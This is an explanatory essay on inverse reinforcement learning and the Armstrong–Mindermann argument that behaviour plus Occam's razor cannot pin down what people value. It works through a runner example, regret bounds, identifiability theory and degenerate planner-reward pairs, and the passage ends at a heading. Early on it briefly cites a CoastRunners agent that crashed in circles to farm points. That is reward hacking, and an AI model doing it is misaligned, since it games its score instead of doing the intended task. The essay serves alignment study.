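# Occam's razor, human irrationality and learning what people value

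## Learning what people want from what they do

Inverse reinforcement learning is the part of machine learning that tries to infer what someone wants from what they do. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes down a numerical score, and the machine finds by trial and error the behaviour that earns the most of it. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell's 2000 paper *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* reversed the problem, with behaviour as the input and the score as the output. It assumed the behaviour was optimal, which is a poor assumption about people, who put things off, misjudge odds and forget things. A program that watches people therefore has to estimate both what they want and how well they pursue it. Since 2017, researchers in AI safety have disputed whether watching alone could ever distinguish the two.

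Researchers try to infer what people want from what they do because wants are hard to write down. Chess has an easy score of 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, but housework has no such score. The survey *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) repeats an older complaint that reinforcement learning gives engineers no way to work out which score would train a robot to clean a table. A score that looks right can also train the wrong behavior. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a program that never finished the course in the boat-racing game CoastRunners, because a bug let it run up a high score by crashing round in circles.

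If nobody can write the score down, a machine might be able to learn it from the people it serves. Arbital's *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, an essay on keeping AI systems under control, describes a three-step plan: observe what the user says and does, infer the user's preferences, and then try to improve the world accordingly, perhaps asking questions along the way. Engineers can start building such systems now, which the essay counts as a major advantage, but inferring the preferences is the difficult step.

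### Why not copy the behaviour?

A simpler approach, called imitation learning, is to copy what the person does without working out what they want. The program is trained on pairs of situations and actions to do whatever the person would have done. Rawat and Rust note that this does not require assuming the person acted well. For the same reason, the program cannot correct the person's mistakes, such as forgetting things, and will repeat them.

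MIT's *building machines better understand human goals* gives the example of someone who does not realise that they will need two hands free before opening the refrigerator. A machine that imitated this person would also arrive at the door with its hands full. The team's model assumes that people plan only a few steps ahead, so it can infer a person's goal even from a plan too short-sighted to succeed. A machine that knows the goal and foresees the failure can then help the person.

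Armstrong and Mindermann give three circumstances in which learning a score is better than copying behaviour: when the machine has to outperform the person, when it has to work in a new environment, and when people need to understand what it is doing. The score is also usually much shorter to write down than the behaviour. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* quotes Ng and Russell's description of it as the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". If a program has learned how a driver weighs speed against safety, and not just what she does at each junction on her usual roads, it can plan a route through a town she has never seen.

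Economists have the same reason for estimating preferences. Denmark has long had one of the highest taxes on new cars in the world, and the rate has hardly varied, so there is almost no record of what Danes do when cars are cheap. A model that only summarises past behaviour is little help in predicting the effects of a tax cut. Rawat and Rust describe how Gillingham and colleagues used choices made under the high tax to estimate what Danish car owners want, then computed what the same people would do at other rates. They found that lowering the tax on new cars and raising the tax on petrol could leave most citizens better off, raise more revenue and cut emissions.

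The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps. Engineers fitted a score with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips to capture how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery against one another. Recommendations based on that score improved route quality by 16 to 24%. Assuming that people choose sensibly does little harm here, because most people make the same trips repeatedly and a bad choice wastes only a few minutes. The assumption is much harder to defend for diet, savings or exercise, where people often say they act against their own aims.

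### A runner and her week

Suppose a woman faces only two situations, a weekday evening and a Saturday, and in each she can either go for a run or watch television. She watches television every weekday evening and runs every Saturday. Perhaps she wants to rest on weekdays, or perhaps she wants to run but doesn't manage to.

The formal terms for this question come from Armstrong and Mindermann. A *state* is a situation, and an *action* is something the person can do in it. Their general setting also has a starting state and a table of the probabilities of each next state, given the current state and action. This is a Markov decision process without the reward. The runner's table is trivial because the calendar determines the next state whatever she does.

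A *policy*, written π, is a rule that gives the person's action in every state. With two states and two actions there are four possible policies, and hers is "television on weekday evenings, run on Saturdays". A *reward function*, R, assigns each action in each state a number between −1 and 1, and represents what she wants. Hers consists of four numbers, which nobody can see.

Armstrong and Mindermann call the link between a person's wants and her behaviour the *planner*, p. It is a function that takes in a reward function and puts out a policy, and it includes all of her rationality, irrationality and bias. The planner has to specify what she would do under every possible reward function, including the ones she does not have. For example, it specifies whether she would still go running on Saturdays if she loathed it. Her actual behaviour never reveals this, because she only ever acts on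 the wants she has.

A planner and a reward function that together produce the policy, so that p(R) = π, form a *decomposition* of that policy, or a compatible pair. The two answers to the question about the runner are two decompositions:

| | She wants rest | She wants to run and fails |
|---|---|---|
| Reward, weekday evening | television 1, run 0 | television 0, run 1 |
| Reward, Saturday | television 0, run 1 | television 0, run 1 |
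| Planner | takes the action with the highest reward | does so on Saturdays; on weekday evenings sits down whatever the reward |
| Resulting policy | television on weekdays, run on Saturdays | television on weekdays, run on Saturdays |
| Regret over a week | 0 | 5 |

The last row needs a definition. *Regret* is how much reward a person loses by following a policy instead of the best one. In symbols, the regret of policy π under reward function R, starting from state s, is

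Reg(π, R)(s) = V\*(s) − V^π(s),

where V^π(s) is the total reward that someone can expect from s onwards by following π, and V\*(s) is the total under the best possible policy. Count five weekday evenings and one Saturday. If she wants to run and fails, the best policy would have earned her 6 and she earns 1, so her regret is 5. If she wants rest, she already has everything she could get.

Regret also measures how much a person loses when an assistant misjudges what she wants. Suppose a program arranges the woman's evenings, either booking a running partner or keeping her diary clear, and she goes along with whatever it arranges. If she wants rest and the program books the partner five evenings a week, she loses 5. She loses the same amount if she wants to run and it keeps those evenings clear. In this example, a program that copied her behaviour would keep them clear, and so would one that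 assumed she was perfectly rational.

More observation will not help. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer has perfect knowledge of the person's policy and the environment. The observer can already predict every action, so watching the runner's evenings for another ten years would teach them nothing new. Real observers face additional problems, because they see a limited sample and have to guess at what the person knew.

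### Two standard planners

Most work on inverse reinforcement learning avoids the problem by fixing the planner in advance. The first common choice is the fully rational planner, which takes the action with the highest value in every state. The value Q(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s plus the reward the person can expect afterwards. If the runner plans this way and spends evenings watching television, then television must be worth at least as much to her as running.

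The second choice allows for slips. Under *Boltzmann rationality*, which researchers also call noisy rationality, better actions are exponentially more likely than worse ones:

P(a | s) = exp(β·Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β·Q(s, b)), with the sum running over all the actions b open in s.

The number β, called the inverse temperature after the term in physics, sets how reliable the person is. At β = 0 she picks at random, and as β grows she approaches the fully rational planner. At β = 1, she chooses an action worth 1 over an action worth 0 about 73% of the time, since e/(e + 1) ≈ 0.73, and at β = 3 she does so about 95% of the time. A Boltzmann planner's policy assigns probabilities to actions, which slightly extends the definition above. The Boltzmann assumption fits several sets of data on human choices better than perfect rationality does, and Ziebart and colleagues based an influential method on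 it in 2008.

Economists reached the same formula from different assumptions. Rawat and Rust show that it follows if people always take the best action but respond to passing influences on their preferences that the observer cannot see. On this account, the runner who skips one Saturday has not made a mistake; perhaps her knee hurt. The same probabilities can therefore be interpreted as random error or as hidden reasons, and choosing between the two already involves a judgement about what counts as a mistake.

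The larger weakness of this model is that it assumes random errors, whereas many human errors are systematic. They can come from inconsistency over time, limited planning or false beliefs, for example. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that repeated suboptimal actions then distort the inference. Suppose that on weekday evenings running is really worth 1 to the runner and television 0, with β = 1. Under Boltzmann rationality, she has a 27% chance of watching television on any one evening and about a 1 in 700 chance of doing so five evenings in a row. If the values are reversed, the chance of five in a row is about 1 in 5. A week in which she watches television every weekday evening therefore shifts the odds by a factor of about 148 towards the conclusion that she wants rest, and two such weeks shift them by a factor of about 22,000. If she actually wants to run but gives in each time because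 she comes home tired, the program assigns a higher probability to the wrong answer with every week of data.

A better planner would include her actual weakness. Filan (2020), introducing an interview with the researcher Rohin Shah on the podcast AXRP, says that people don't achieve their goals optimally, and that nobody knows exactly how they fall short, so it can't simply be written in. Shah's project was to learn the shortcomings and the goals at the same time. The program then faces the same problem as in the table above, which has two decompositions of one policy.

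### Occam's razor as a rule of probability

When two explanations fit the evidence equally well, people often prefer the simpler one, a habit known as Occam's razor. The online notebook *Occam's Razor* (2016) notes that William of Ockham never stated the principle in any of its usual modern senses. His rule was that one should not multiply entities beyond necessity, and it is debatable how close that is to a preference for simpler theories. The notebook also expresses doubt that the modern preference has much to recommend it.

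Applying Occam's razor to planners and reward functions requires a measure of simplicity. Armstrong and Mindermann use *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs a description of the object. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a very short program can print it. The record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has no program much shorter than the record itself. No general procedure can compute Kolmogorov complexity for every object, so it serves as a theoretical ideal rather than a practical tool.

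A *simplicity prior* turns the measure into probabilities. An explanation's prior probability, which is its probability before anyone looks at the evidence, is proportional to 2^(−K), where K is its complexity. Each extra bit of complexity halves this probability. One reason for this formula is that a particular program of K bits turns up with probability 2^(−K) if each bit is chosen by tossing a coin. If one explanation is 10 bits shorter than another, it starts with odds of 2^10 (1,024) to 1 in its favour.

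Evidence normally changes those odds. If the shorter explanation predicts badly, it soon loses its lead. Evidence can't change the odds between decompositions of a known policy, because every compatible pair produces exactly the observed behaviour. The final odds therefore equal the starting odds, which depend on the length of the pair as a whole. If the runner wants to run and fails, her reward function is short ("running is good") but her planner needs a clause about weekday evenings. If she wants rest, the planner is short and the reward function needs the extra clause. Even with two situations it is hard to say which pair is shorter, and a real person's planner and reward function would both be enormous.

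Complexity also depends on the programming language. For any two languages there is a constant, roughly the length of a translator from one to the other, and no object's complexity differs between them by more than that constant. But the constant can be arbitrarily large. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a language in which the code for one chosen pair is the single symbol 0 and the code for every other pair is extremely long, so any pair can be made the simplest. They exclude such languages by asking for a "reasonable" one, and they admit that defining "reasonable" is a long-standing open problem. In ordinary prediction the constant matters less as data accumulate. Here the data never distinguish between the candidate pairs. If one pair is simpler than another by 10 bits, it is certain to remain simpler in a different language only if the constant is below 5 bits, far less than the length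 of any real translator.

Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann argued that a simplicity prior, in any reasonable language, could not lead even an observer who knows everything a person does to the decomposition that people would judge reasonable, because behaviour fits every reward function and some useless decompositions are about as simple as any. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) in Oxford announced their paper when the machine-learning conference NeurIPS accepted it for 2018. In a post on the forum LessWrong dated 7 October 2019 (GreaterWrong, 2019), Daniel Kokotajlo objected that they had not shown the reasonable decomposition to be any more complex than the simplest one.

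## Why behaviour alone is compatible with every reward function

For any policy π and any reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. Armstrong and Mindermann prove this as their Theorem 1 by taking p to be the planner that returns π for every reward function.

For the runner, this planner describes a woman who would watch television every weekday evening and run every Saturday no matter what she wanted. Her week would be the same whether she loved running, hated it or was completely indifferent. The second half of the theorem is that if a planner can produce a policy at all, some reward function makes it do so. Her week therefore excludes very few planners. It does exclude one that sends her running every weekday evening whatever she wants, because that planner could never have produced the week she had.

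The theorem holds even when the observer knows the whole policy, and an observer who had seen less would have more candidates left. It also covers policies more complex than the runner's. Armstrong and Mindermann work with policies that give one definite action in each state, regardless of what came before, but they note that the state can include the person's whole history and that the same setting can imitate random choices.

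### Counting the runner's planners

Suppose the runner's rewards can only be −1, 0 or 1. Her four rewards can then take 3^4 = 81 combinations, each of which is a reward function. A planner assigns one of her 4 possible policies to each reward function, so there are 4^81 possible planners, or about 6 × 10^48.

On one of the 81 reward functions, she wants to run every day. Exactly a quarter of the planners map this reward function to the policy she actually follows, because a planner can map it to any of four policies and its other 80 assignments make no difference. The same is true of each of the other 80 reward functions, including the one on which she hates running every day.

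If the observer considers all planners equally likely, whatever she wants, then P(π | R) = 1/4 for every R. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each reward function by this likelihood, then rescales the results to sum to 1. Since the likelihood is the same for every reward function, the rescaling cancels it and the posterior equals the prior. An observer who was 90% sure that she likes running will still be 90% sure after learning everything she would ever do.

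A uniform prior over planners is extreme, and other priors let the observer learn something. Suppose the observer gives the fully rational planner an extra 10% and spreads the other 90% evenly over all planners. A reward function under which her week is strictly the best one now has a likelihood of 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.325. A reward function under which some other week would be better has a likelihood of 0.225. Her behaviour therefore favours the first by about 1.44 to 1, but all of that shift comes from the 10%, which the observer chose before watching her. Armstrong and Mindermann write that the likelihood of a policy given a reward function is undefined without probabilities for the planners. They compare this to Hume's point that no "ought" follows from an "is" without extra assumptions.

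### What stays ambiguous when the planner is known

Rewards are hard to recover even when the observer knows the person's planner. If the observer is certain that the runner is fully rational, 36 of the 81 reward functions still fit what she did that week, including the one that gives every action a reward of 0.

Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh divided such ambiguities into two kinds in 2016, and Armstrong and Mindermann add the one from their own theorem:

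| Source of the ambiguity | What behaviour leaves open | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Scale ("representational") | adding a constant to every reward, or multiplying them all by a positive number | nothing, but the order of preference stays the same, so it does no harm |
| Too few environments ("experimental") | rewards that recommend the same actions here and different ones elsewhere | watching the same rational person where actions have different consequences |
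| Unknown planner | every reward function | an assumption about the planner or the reward |

Observing behaviour in more environments can't resolve the last of these, because a planner that ignores the reward function can specify behaviour in a thousand environments as easily as in one.

Most of the work on known planners concerns an ambiguity called *potential-based shaping*. Let γ, the discount factor, be a number between 0 and 1 that says how much a reward counts if it comes one step later. Let Φ be any function that assigns a number to each state. The shaped reward is

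R̃(s, a) = R(s, a) + Φ(s) − γ·E[Φ(s′)],

where s′ is the next state and E is the average over the states that might follow. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that a Boltzmann planner with β = 1 behaves identically under R and R̃. Shaping subtracts γ·E[Φ(s′)] from the immediate reward, but it also raises the value of being in the next state by Φ(s′), so these two changes cancel. What remains is Φ(s), which raises the value of every action in state s equally. Boltzmann choice probabilities depend only on the differences between actions, so they don't change.

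Suppose a student dislikes studying, which has a reward of −1, but studying is certain to make her a lawyer on the next step, and being a lawyer has a reward of 10. With γ = 0.9, studying is worth −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8 to her. Now let Φ be −10 for the state of being a lawyer and 0 for every other state. The shaped reward for studying is −1 + 9 = 8, and the shaped reward for being a lawyer is 0. On the second account, she loves studying and doesn't care about the career. Both accounts predict that she will study.

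The original and shaped rewards predict different behaviour if the profession closes to new entrants. Under the original rewards, she would give up studying for any alternative with a reward above −1. Under the shaped rewards, she would carry on. Rawat and Rust point out that rewards which fit the same behaviour can predict different behaviour once the consequences of actions change. They also show how to fit any set of choice probabilities perfectly, by setting the reward for each action to the logarithm of the probability that the person takes it. This treats all of the person's foresight as immediate likes and dislikes, so a good fit to past behaviour is no evidence that the rewards are right.

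### What identification theory recovers

Economists and machine-learning researchers have worked out what an observer must know, besides behaviour, to recover the rewards. Kang connects the two literatures and shows that, for a Boltzmann planner with known transition probabilities and a known discount factor, two reward functions produce the same policy if and only if they differ by a shaping term. More data on the same person in the same environment can't remove this ambiguity.

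Economists usually address this with an *anchor action*, an action in each state whose reward the observer already knows. In John Rust's 1987 model of when to replace bus engines, the anchor is replacing the engine, because the modeller supplies the cost of a new one. Magnac and Thesmar proved in 2002 that knowing the anchor rewards is enough to recover all the others. The ratio of two choice probabilities gives the difference in value between the two actions. The known reward fixes the level of those values, and the observer can then subtract each action's expected future value to find its immediate reward.

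The runner example shows why this works and what it assumes. Suppose she is a Boltzmann planner with β = 1 and watches television on 73% of weekday evenings, so television is worth 1 more to her than running on weekdays. She has four unknown rewards, but her behaviour gives the observer only two numbers, one for weekdays and one for Saturdays. If the observer assumes television has a reward of 0 in both states, only two unknowns remain and the solution is unique, with running worth −1 on weekdays. If television is really worth 0.5 on weekdays, running is worth −0.5, and her behaviour would not reveal the mistake.

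Kang describes the anchor as a normalisation that does not restrict which preferences the model can represent, whereas Rawat and Rust call it "far from innocuous". Both are correct, because any anchor will fit the behaviour in the original environment, but a wrong one can give wrong predictions elsewhere. For example, we cannot tell from the runner's evenings whether she enjoys Saturdays more than weekdays, which an employer offering her a four-day week would need to know.

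There are other ways to reduce the ambiguity:

- Cao and colleagues (2021), whom Rawat and Rust cite, proved that watching an agent in two environments with sufficiently different transition probabilities identifies the rewards up to a constant.
- Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning trains a classifier to distinguish the expert's behaviour from a program's, then splits the classifier's score into a reward and a shaping term. Kang shows that this recovers the reward up to a constant if the reward depends only on the state, every action has one certain result, the states are sufficiently connected and the training reaches its exact optimum. Without any one of these conditions, the ambiguity can return.
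- Some predictions are the same for every reward function that fits, so an observer can make them without knowing which one is right.

Observers can also assume the reward and infer the beliefs. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis players in which researchers assumed that a server wants to win the game, with a reward of 1 for winning and 0 for losing. They could then estimate what the players believed about how the direction of a serve affects their chances. Observers can infer beliefs from behaviour if they assume the reward, or infer the reward if they assume the beliefs and the planner, but they cannot infer all three together without further restrictions.

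### Predicting an agent in new surroundings

Real observers see behaviour in some environments and have to predict it in others. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, calculated the limits of such predictions under favourable conditions. In their main results, the observer sees both the agent's decisions and its score. The agent chooses whatever its own model of the world ranks highest, and that model correctly predicts the effect of each decision in the environment where the agent is observed. The observer doesn't know the rest of the model.

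Bellot and colleagues give the example of a medical AI that chooses between two treatments for patients whose blood pressure also affects the disease. In the original data, 40% of patients have blood pressure at a particular level. The AI then has to treat patients who all take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at that level. Bellot and colleagues construct two causal models that fit the original data equally well. In the first, treatment 1 would succeed for 80% of the patients taking the second drug and treatment 0 for 20%. In the second, treatment 1 would succeed for 40% and treatment 0 for 80%. The models differ in how the other 60% of patients would respond if their blood pressure changed, which nobody has observed. An observer can't tell which model the AI has learned, so they can't predict which treatment it will choose.

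The observer can rule out treatment 0 only if treatment 1 does better on every model that fits the data. In this example, the smallest possible advantage of treatment 1 is

P₁(Z = 1, Y = 1) + P₀(Z = 1, Y = 0) − 1 = 0.4 + 0.2 − 1 = −0.4,

where the subscript is the treatment, Z = 1 means blood pressure at the new fixed level, and Y = 1 means that the treatment succeeds. The result is negative, so the observer can't rule out treatment 0. Neither probability can be larger than the share of patients who already had that blood pressure, so the sum can only be positive if that share was more than half. Behaviour is a better guide to new conditions that were already common in the old ones.

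Observing the agent in several environments makes the bounds tighter. But Bellot and colleagues prove that no amount of data on the agent's past behaviour can rule out any decision if the agent learns only that something has changed, not how. The same is true if the observer can't see what the agent is trying to maximise and assumes nothing about how that quantity relates to anything visible. This last case is closest to inferring what a person wants. The uncertainty about the medical AI is narrower than the uncertainty in Theorem 1, because Bellot and colleagues assume that the agent maximises its score. A person's false beliefs are only one part of what Armstrong and Mindermann call her planner.

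### How much a wrong guess can cost

If no reward function can be ruled out, a cautious program might look for the policy whose worst case is least bad. Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem by Everitt and colleagues (2017) to show how little this can achieve. That theorem concerned a machine that receives a corrupted version of its reward signal, and if the corruption can take any form, the machine is as ignorant as a program that knows only the person's policy. For every policy π,

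max over R of Reg(π, R)(s) ≥ ½ · (max over π′ and R of Reg(π′, R)(s)).

Whatever the program does, there is some reward function under which its regret is at least half the largest regret any policy could have.

In a single choice between two actions whose rewards lie between −1 and 1, if the program always chooses the first action, its regret could be 2, the maximum, because the person might value that action at −1 and the other at 1. If the program flips a coin, its expected reward in that case is 0 and its regret is 1. No other probability gives a lower worst-case regret, because a program that chooses the first action with probability q has a regret of 2q if the second action is the good one and 2(1 − q) if the first is, and one of these is always at least 1.

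The general bound follows from comparing R with its negative, −R. Whatever a policy earns under R, it loses under −R. Its regrets under R and −R therefore add up to the gap between the best and worst totals available under R, so at least one of them must be half that gap or more. For a program that arranges the runner's six evenings, any fixed timetable risks a regret of 12 a week, and tossing a coin each evening reduces this to 6. These worst-case figures don't measure how likely such a loss is. Someone who thinks that people mostly like what they choose would expect a much smaller loss.

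Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, turn this reasoning into a method for cases where the observer knows something about the planner. They point out that most existing methods pick an arbitrary reward function that fits and treat it as the true one, without estimating the possible loss. They instead choose the action with the smallest worst-case loss over all the reward functions that fit, and report that loss.

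In one of their cases, an expert falls short of the best possible result by at most a known amount, t. Suppose the observer knows that the runner loses at most 0.5 by choosing television on a weekday evening. A program that always chose television could lose 0.5, and one that tossed a coin could lose 1, since television might be better by as much as 2. Choosing television 80% of the time limits the loss to 0.4, whichever option is better. Once t reaches 2, every reward function is possible again and the best choice is again a coin toss. The method minimises the worst-case loss given what the observer knows, but Lazzati and Metelli accept that this loss may still be too large, in which case the observer needs more information or has to accept a weaker guarantee.

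### Is the theorem trivial?

Nobody believes that the runner would keep the same timetable whatever she wanted, so a theorem whose proof depends on a planner that ignores the reward might seem to have little to do with people. Armstrong and Mindermann concede much of this objection. They call their proof "trivial" and say the result is not surprising, because it assumes nothing about how people plan. The theorem does not apply to methods that restrict the planner.

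"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" places this result among the No Free Lunch theorems, a family named after David Wolpert and William Macready's work on search methods in the 1990s. No search method does better than any other when averaged over every possible problem. Engineers still build search methods that work, because the problems they face are not a random sample of all possible problems. Similarly, any number could come after 2, 4, 6, 8, but most people still expect 10. People usually justify this expectation with a simplicity prior.

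The planner in the proof, which ignores what the runner wants, isn't complicated. Once a program contains her policy, it needs only a short extra instruction to return that policy whatever the reward. The observer therefore can't reject this planner as too complicated and look for a more natural account of her week. Theorem 1 would matter little if a simplicity prior could rule out such planners, so the importance of Armstrong and Mindermann's argument depends on their second result, which concerns simplicity.

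## What a simplicity prior does and does not rule out

The usual answer to a No Free Lunch theorem is to favour simple explanations. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, imagine people who have seen a blue sky for 1,000 years. If every sequence of sky colours is equally likely, the blue days carry no information about tomorrow, and green is as likely as blue. A simplicity prior favours blue, as most people would expect. The program for "blue until tomorrow, then green" is longer than the very short program for "always blue" because it must also contain the date of the change. Specifying one day among about 365,000 takes between 18 and 19 bits, which puts the odds against a change to green tomorrow at roughly 365,000 to 1.

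Almost none of the problems that the no-free-lunch theorems average over have a pattern to learn. Fewer than 1 in 500,000 strings of 1,000 bits can be produced by a program at least 20 bits shorter than the string. Real data are more compressible. In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) used trained neural networks to compress the labels in image and tabular datasets, and most of the labels shrank far below the size that random ones would need. They also found that the language model GPT-3 strongly favoured number sequences with short descriptions, and that language models with random, untrained weights had the same bias. They argue that a single learner with a bias towards simplicity can therefore do well on many unrelated problems.

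A simplicity prior provides limited help even in ordinary learning. Lattimore and Hutter prove that some classification methods beat guessing under a simplicity prior, but they call this result "extremely weak". A learner that picks the simplest rule also still needs varied examples. Suppose the correct label for a four-digit binary string is its first digit. A learner that has seen only the eight strings beginning with 0 will probably conclude that the label is always 0, and will then mislabel the other eight. In *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution*, Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter (2016) studied search problems, such as finding the mixture of chemicals that gives patients the best chance of recovery. Some search methods do better than others under a simplicity prior, but under weak assumptions no computable method does much better than trying options at random.

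A few strings beginning with 1 would correct the learner's mistake, because the two rules predict different labels for them. But all decompositions of a known policy make the same predictions. Armstrong's post *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* compares them to a theory in which tiny invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity requires. No experiment could distinguish this theory from general relativity. Occam's razor favours general relativity, but a physicist who believed in the angels would still calculate every orbit correctly.

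A false belief about what someone wants can do harm even if it predicts their behaviour perfectly. A reader of the post gave the example of someone who drinks coffee every day and has never taken heroin. He might prefer to drink less coffee but be unable to wake up without it, or he might be happy on heroin and be making a mistake by never trying it. Either account can fit everything he does if combined with a suitable theory of his errors, but a program that acted on the second would give him heroin.

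### Three degenerate explanations of the runner's week

*Impossibility of deducing preferences and rationality from human policy* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018), a version of the Occam's razor paper under a different title, bases its argument about simplicity on three compatible pairs. These pairs are *degenerate*, meaning that anyone who has the policy can build them mechanically without knowing anything else about the person.

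- The *indifferent planner*, p_π, returns the policy π whatever the reward. This is the planner from the proof of Theorem 1, and here it comes with a reward of 0 for everything.
- The *greedy planner*, p_g, takes the action with the highest immediate reward and ignores what happens afterwards. It comes with a reward function R_π that gives 1 to whatever the policy does in each state and 0 to everything else.
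- The *negated greedy pair* reverses both parts. The planner −p_g takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and −R_π gives −1 to whatever the policy does and 0 to everything else.

For the runner, they look like this:

| | Indifferent pair (p_π, 0) | Greedy pair (p_g, R_π) | Negated greedy pair (−p_g, −R_π) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward, weekday evening | television 0, run 0 | television 1, run 0 | television −1, run 0 |
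| Reward, Saturday | television 0, run 0 | television 0, run 1 | television 0, run −1 |
| Planner | returns her usual week whatever the reward | takes the action with the highest reward | takes the action with the lowest reward |
| Regret over a week | 0 | 0 | 6 |

The greedy pair is the earlier account, in which she wants to rest on weekdays. It might even be true of her, but it is degenerate because the same method works for anybody. For example, it would imply that a man who keeps losing his keys likes losing them.

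Suppose a program arranges her evenings to maximise one of these rewards. If it uses the zero reward, every timetable is equally good, so its choice depends on how it breaks ties. It could book a running partner or throw away her shoes. If it uses R_π, it will keep her weekday evenings clear and book the partner for Saturday, as a program that merely copied her would. Learning R_π therefore has no advantage over copying her, because R_π contains no goal that she could pursue better.

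A program that maximises −R_π will send her running on all five weekday evenings and keep her at home on Saturday. If she wants to run every day, she loses only 1 a week, compared with 5 under the program using R_π. The smaller loss is luck, because if she wants rest on weekdays and a run on Saturday, she loses 6. Armstrong's *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…* gave an informal version of the construction, and one commenter there applied it to his own morning. He had picked up a kitchen knife and made a sandwich rather than stabbing himself, but the reward for the negated pair ranks the stabbing higher.

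### Why the degenerate pairs are short

A simplicity prior would deal with these pairs if they were long, but Armstrong and Mindermann show that they are not. They start from six basic operations:

| Operation | Starts with | Produces |
|---|---|---|
| f₁ | a planner p | the pair (p, 0) |
| f₂ | a reward function R | the pair (p_g, R) |
| f₃ | a pair (p, R) | the policy p(R) |
| f₄ | a pair (p, R) | the pair (−p, −R) |
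| f₅ | a policy π | the indifferent planner p_π |
| f₆ | a policy π | the reward function R_π |

Each of these takes only a few lines in an ordinary programming language. The greedy planner, for example, is a loop that looks up the reward for each action and keeps the best one so far. The negated planner −p flips the sign of any reward it is given and then runs p, so (−p)(−R) = p(R), and the pair (−p, −R) produces the same policy as (p, R).

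Chaining the operations turns any pair that is compatible with π into a degenerate one:

F₁(p, R) = f₁(f₅(f₃(p, R))) = (p_π, 0)

F₂(p, R) = f₂(f₆(f₃(p, R))) = (p_g, R_π)

F₃(p, R) = f₄(F₂(p, R)) = (−p_g, −R_π)

F₄(p, R) = f₄(p, R) = (−p, −R)

In one pair, the runner wants to run every day but fails on weekdays. A program for F₁ runs this pair's planner on its reward to work out what she does in a week, then outputs a new planner that always returns that week, together with a reward of 0. The output no longer contains her wish to run, although the program used it to compute her week.

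The next step is to measure how much these operations add to the length of a pair. Let K_L(p, R) be the Kolmogorov complexity of a pair in the programming language L. A language is *c-reasonable* if, for every pair and each of the four chained operations,

K_L(F_i(p, R)) − K_L(p, R) ≤ c.

In other words, no operation adds more than c bits. Each operation is a fixed piece of code, so any general-purpose language satisfies this for some c, and the definition rules languages out only if c has to be small. Armstrong and Mindermann call a language reasonable if its c is "intuitively low enough", but give no number. The definition excludes the contrived language described earlier, because turning its one short pair into a degenerate pair would add an enormous number of bits.

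**Proposition 7.** In a c-reasonable language, each of the three degenerate pairs is within c bits of the simplest pair compatible with the policy.

To prove this, let (p\*, R\*) be the simplest compatible pair. Applying F₁ to it gives (p_π, 0) and adds at most c bits, so

K_L(p_π, 0) ≤ K_L(p\*, R\*) + c.

The indifferent pair is also compatible with the policy, so it can't be simpler than the simplest compatible pair:

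K_L(p\*, R\*) ≤ K_L(p_π, 0).

The two complexities therefore differ by at most c. The same argument with F₂ and F₃ covers the greedy pair and its negative.

The proof of Proposition 7 doesn't use any facts about people. It holds for every policy, including those of a runner, a chess program and a thermostat. In the published NeurIPS reviews of Armstrong and Mindermann's paper, one reviewer complained that it made strong claims about human behaviour without any experiments on humans. Proposition 7 doesn't need experiments. The complaint has more force against the further claim that the intended pair is longer than the degenerate ones, because that claim depends on what people are like.

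### Close to the shortest is not the same as shortest

Under a simplicity prior, a small difference in length can be decisive. A pair that is 20 bits shorter than another gets 2^20, or about a million, times the prior probability. When c is 20 or more, Proposition 7 allows the intended pair to be either 20 bits shorter or 20 bits longer than a degenerate pair. The proposition limits how much longer the degenerate pairs can be than the shortest pair, but it doesn't identify which pair is shortest.

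A c that seems low to a programmer can still allow enormous odds. In Python, if the name `pi` already stands for her policy, the indifferent planner is `lambda R: pi`. That is 12 characters, or 96 bits at the usual 8 bits per character, which allows odds of 2^96 to one, or about 8 × 10^28 to one. A more compact language would need fewer bits, but even 24 bits, a quarter of that length, would allow odds of more than 16 million to one.

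In a related objection, another NeurIPS reviewer pointed out that the submission put no upper limit on its constant, C, and that the number of pairs that might be simpler than the degenerate ones grows exponentially with C. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible programs, so a margin of 20 bits allows about a million times as many. The reviewer asked for bounds on C to make the result more meaningful.

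The same reviewer also questioned the submission's step from showing that the degenerate pairs are short to concluding that the intended pair is longer. The formal argument assumed that describing a person's biases takes more than 5C bits on top of describing their policy, and the reviewer thought the 5 had been "chosen in a seemingly contrived way" to make the proof work. After reading Armstrong and Mindermann's reply, the reviewer found the assumption convincing and raised the paper's score. The version with the propositions above states the claim that the intended pair is more complex as Conjecture 9, and gives informal arguments for it but no proof.

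We also can't prove from c-reasonableness alone that some other pair is simpler than the intended one. We could add one symbol to an ordinary programming language and have it stand for the intended pair. The intended pair would then be one symbol long, which would make it simpler than any other pair, including the degenerate ones. Proposition 7 would still hold with about the same c, because a program could write the new symbol and then apply any of the four operations to it. An engineer couldn't use this language to discover what someone wants, since only a person who already knew the intended pair could define the symbol.

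Even if the intended pair were the simplest, it might not have most of the probability. A rival 20 bits longer would be about a million times less probable, but a million such rivals would together have about as much probability as the intended pair. If the rivals implied many different actions, their effects might largely cancel out, but if they all contained the same mistake, a program that averaged over them could act on it.

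### Telling a reward from its opposite

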